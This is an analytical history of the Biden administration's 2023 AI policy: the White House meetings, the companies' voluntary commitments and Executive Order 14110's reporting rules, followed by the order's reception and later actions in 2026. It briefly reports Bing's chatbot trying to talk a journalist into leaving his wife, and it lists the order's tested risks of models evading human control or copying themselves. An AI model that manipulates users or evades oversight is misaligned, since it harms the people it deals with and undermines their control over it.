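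The White House could fairly answer that it had called the meeting to press companies about their own products, and that only chief executives could promise changes. It described the meeting as part of a wider effort that also included researchers, advocates and civil rights groups. But Biden weakened this defence when he asked the executives to "educate us", because that made them advisers as well as the people under pressure. Prabhakar's invitation weakened it further by limiting the discussion to current and near-term risks, the subject that Gebru and other ethics researchers knew best.

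The administration met such critics later. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League was among the experts at Biden's San Francisco meeting on 20 June. On 12 July Harris met consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders, and Prabhakar gave the opening remarks, according to Gaynor's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (2023). Harris told them it was a "false choice" to set innovation against protecting the public, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

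The White House met with critics as well as companies, contrary to the charge that it listened only to industry. But these meetings do not show that the critics had as much influence as the companies. By the time Biden met Buolamwini, the companies had been talking to the White House for almost seven weeks and were already working with it on their commitments. Harris met the civil rights leaders only nine days before those commitments became public.

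## What the briefings changed on the way to the executive order

### The claim about urgency

When Steven Levy of Wired asked Prabhakar in 2024 which issues in the executive order had most engaged Biden after he saw the chatbot demonstration, she replied, "The main thing that changed in that period was his sense of urgency" (interview reposted by the newsletter Ben's Bites). In Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly...* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the signing, Zients recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and that the government had to move "as fast, if not faster than the technology itself".

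Neither Prabhakar nor Zients said the demonstration caused the change. Prabhakar's phrase "in that period" also covers the public excitement over ChatGPT and the science council's meeting with Biden, and Zients gave no date for the instruction. Levy made the connection by opening his article with Prabhakar carrying a laptop into the Oval Office and Biden issuing the order six months later. But he also wrote that it had all happened "because ChatGPT had stunned the world", and that Prabhakar had already been teaching top officials about AI.

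Diamond's report for CNN is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim, because it says AI had already been a priority in the West Wing for weeks before the Oval Office session. Diamond wrote that the surge of interest in ChatGPT had moved AI "from the margins to a central priority". Biden's closing words to his aides that day were a reminder, which suggests they already knew what he was telling them.

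The staff's meeting schedule is better evidence that the pace changed than people's memories of the president's mood. By June, senior officials had been meeting on AI two or three times a week "since earlier this spring", and Biden's closest advisers regularly discussed it at their Saturday strategy meetings. By the autumn, Reed was chairing an AI meeting scheduled three times a week in the Roosevelt Room, with Prabhakar, Sullivan and Brainard among the regulars. Diamond did not say exactly when the spring meetings began. The demonstration may have helped to start them if they began in mid-April, but if they began in late March, it may have been one result of a push already under way.

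The administration moved more slowly than it had hoped. Officials told Diamond in June that they would unveil several policies over the summer, including executive orders, and the budget office's promised guidance for agencies was also due then. Biden signed the order at the end of October, and the budget office released a draft of the guidance a couple of days later. Even so, this was quick for AI policy. The nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had spent months in the White House's approval process, and the European Union had been working on its AI law for more than two years.

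Biden remained interested up to the signing. Boak and O'Brien reported that on the Thursday before it, he went through the order with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the Israel-Hamas war. The long meeting shows that he cared about the order by October, whatever first prompted his interest.

### Other explanations

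Public alarm after the release of ChatGPT explains the timing best. In early 2023 people worried about plagiarism and lost jobs, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife. Congress held a flurry of hearings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP official, told Diamond that "everyone – Congress and the White House – went into high gear". Members of Congress had not seen ChatGPT write a song in the Oval Office, so something else must have prompted them to act, and it probably prompted the White House too.

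Zients's arrival as chief of staff in February 2023 probably mattered as well, because a chief of staff can put a subject on the calendar every week, which a single demonstration cannot do. His office steered the frequent staff meetings, and in June he said that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks". One senior official called him an "accelerator" of the work, though officials have reason to speak well of the chief of staff. His influence is also difficult to separate from ChatGPT's, because he took over just as interest in the chatbot was growing rapidly.

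According to the Politico profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Biden and Zients had put Bruce Reed in charge of AI strategy. That spring, Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology briefed him. Harris told him that society had fought its first battle with AI over social media, and "we lost". Reed said the meeting hardened his belief that generative AI would shake the foundations of American life, so he must already have held some form of it. When Tim Wu joined the White House in early 2021 to work on competition policy, Reed handed him a card of technology problems to tackle, and the last was AI.

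Politico's profile of Reed credits him with leading the creation of the executive order, while TIME's profile of Prabhakar gives her much of the credit. If Politico is right, Harris's conversation with Reed may have influenced the order as much as anything Biden saw on a laptop, but the profile dates that conversation only to "this spring".

White House officials would have been receptive to Harris's argument because regret about social media was already common among them. Biden believed the government had been late to deal with social media's risks and that young people's mental health was now suffering. "We've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology," Zients told Axios in July, describing what officials had learned from the experience. This regret predated ChatGPT. Reed had co-written an attack on the social media companies in 2020, and Biden had campaigned against their legal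 immunity for what users post. The regret helps explain why officials thought delay was dangerous, but not why it led to work on AI in early 2023.

The weakest explanation for the order is that a film inspired it. Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Reed. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. The film opened on 12 July, but Diamond had reported in June that executive orders were on the way, so it cannot explain the decision to write one or the staff meetings in spring. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, and Forbes went further with the headline *Mission Impossible, Biden Deepfakes and Barack Obama Inspired New White House...* (2023). Both relied on Reed, who said only that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film, on top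 of any concerns he already had.

Barack Obama's influence also came too late to explain the first burst of activity, because the administration was already moving quickly by June. TheBlaze (2023), citing NBC News, reported that Biden and Obama discussed AI by telephone that month and that Biden then asked Obama to work on policy with his team. Obama stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan about the order, and aides said he had also helped lay the groundwork for the companies' voluntary commitments. He may therefore have influenced what the administration did.

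### From the May request to the July commitments

The link between the chief executives' visit and a later policy is much clearer. On 4 May the White House asked the companies to propose rules, and Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they might accept. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

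The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would share with each other, governments and researchers what they learned about managing risks. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers set during training, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or other signals showing users when content was AI-generated, and to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. The last two commitments, which were vaguer, were to research risks to society such as bias and to develop systems that would help with problems like cancer and climate change.

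Two of the three subjects discussed on 4 May led to fairly direct promises. The companies agreed to testing after officials asked how to evaluate AI systems, and to guard their model weights after officials raised security. They had also asked the White House for a second meeting, about cybersecurity, after the first one. The companies promised less on openness, agreeing to describe their systems' limits but saying nothing about revealing their training data.

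Some critics called the pledges toothless, and the document mentioned no penalty for breaking them. According to the Politico profile, officials replied that this was what had been possible in a month. That is a little generous to the administration, since the May meeting had taken place eleven weeks earlier, though officials had also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments in that time.

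On the day of the announcement, Reed and Zients told Axios that pledges would not be enough. Reed said that the government would "have to do a lot more". Zients wanted Congress to pay for experts, give regulators the authority to hold companies to account, and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". The White House also announced that it was already developing an executive order.

### What the executive order required

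In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring the reports.

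Since that definition was hard to apply, Biden set a temporary threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to declare any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

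The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and their red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Biden described these rules as tougher than they were. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". But the reporting rules only required a company with alarming test results to hand them over, and gave no official the power to block the model's release.

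The demonstrations most plausibly influenced the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds had led Biden to make labelling a priority, and that he wanted to stop scammers from telephoning old people in a relative's voice. He had seen fakes of himself. But the companies had already promised in July to work on watermarks, so the idea predated the order. No one has said whether Biden heard a cloned voice before or after that promise.

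The order was also modest compared with what Biden said. He told his audience that when relatives heard their voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you", but on robocalls that use AI, he only encouraged the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency, to consider acting. The order did not require private companies to label anything. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content, then 180 days to write guidance. The budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office used all its time, the last step would come in June 2025.

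The table shows how the concerns raised with Biden, or by his officials, compare with the two later documents.

| Concern | Where it came up | Voluntary commitments | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images and voices | Demonstrations to Biden | Develop watermarks or similar signals | Guidance on labelling; labels for government content |
| Cybersecurity | Oval Office session and 4 May meeting | Guard model weights; let outsiders report flaws | Reports on security of weights; trials of AI to find flaws in government software |
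| Testing | 4 May meeting | Internal and independent tests before release | Red-teaming results to the government; NIST guidelines |
| Openness | 4 May meeting | Public reports on abilities and limits | Reports to the government |
| Jobs | Oval Office session | Nothing specific | Study of the labour market; advice for employers |

These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because an order this long was bound to cover most concerns anyone had raised with the president. Prabhakar told Levy that the administration had deliberately covered a broad set of risks, from fraud and discrimination to jobs and intellectual property, and that this was why the order was so "broad, bulky, large".

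Parts of the order had older origins. Biden told the budget office to set minimum safeguards for the government's own use of AI, based on the Blueprint and the NIST framework, which both predated the demonstrations. He also ordered a pilot of the shared computing resource for researchers that Prabhakar had promoted in March. At the signing, he and Harris traced the order back to the Blueprint and the companies' commitments, and neither mentioned ChatGPT.

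Prabhakar's influence is easier to see in the work the order gave her office. OSTP had to set up a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, to make it harder to order the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. It also had to help lead a hiring drive for AI experts. Prabhakar became vice-chair of a new council coordinating how agencies use AI. She told Levy that the council's meetings had "rich discussion", whereas in most senior meetings the work was already done.

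### Reception and criticism

The order was popular at first with people who disagreed about AI. Experts and industry figures who spoke to Fortune (2023) were largely positive, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was grateful to Biden and Harris. Politico suggested a less flattering reason for this support. Quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), it called the 111-page order a "laundry list" and said its vast scale suggested an effort "to paper over" the tension between rival factions on AI.

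Rob Atkinson thought the White House was frightening people. He ran the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an industry-friendly think tank, and had worked alongside Reed in the 1990s. "We're in a tech panic cycle," he told Politico, and said the White House should be "the voice of reason and caution" instead of joining the panic. Reed answered that the administration was mainly asking every company to take responsibility for the safety of its products, and "that's not too much to ask".

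Reed's answer fits the reporting rules well, since they targeted a small number of very large models and did not stop anyone from releasing one. It does not fully address Atkinson's point about tone. Biden had called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety and invoked a law that he said presidents use "in the most urgent of moments".

Civil rights groups had the opposite worry, that excitement about chatbots would distract the White House from harms AI was already causing, such as biased screening of job applicants. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Politico late that summer that she and her allies were working to keep the administration's attention on those harms. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, which also met with the White House, wanted algorithmic tools to "work for all of us and not just a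 few".

Reed refused to choose between present and future harms, saying, "My job is to lose sleep over both." The order is partly consistent with that. Biden gave the labor secretary a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring, and the housing secretary 180 days to do the same for tenant screening. After the signing, Givens said she was "thrilled" with the attention to current harms.

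But guidance for contractors mostly explains how existing law applies, and it doesn't cover employers who do no business with the government. Police use of AI was a bigger gap. Venkatasubramanian told Boak and O'Brien that the government had struggled with what to do about tools such as facial recognition, which performs unevenly across racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests. Biden asked the attorney general for a report on police use of AI within a year, with recommendations for best practice, and imposed no new limits in the meantime.

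### After Biden left office

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because of concerns about a similar policy. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and industry figures including the venture capitalist David Sacks had objected, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago* (PPC Land). The shorter period probably helped persuade Trump to sign.

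On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that they agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The first four companies had also made the 2023 commitments, but Basu presented the accord as a response to recent AI safety failures, and no known evidence connects it or the June order to Biden's briefings. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, who had also been at the White House on 4 May 2023, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".
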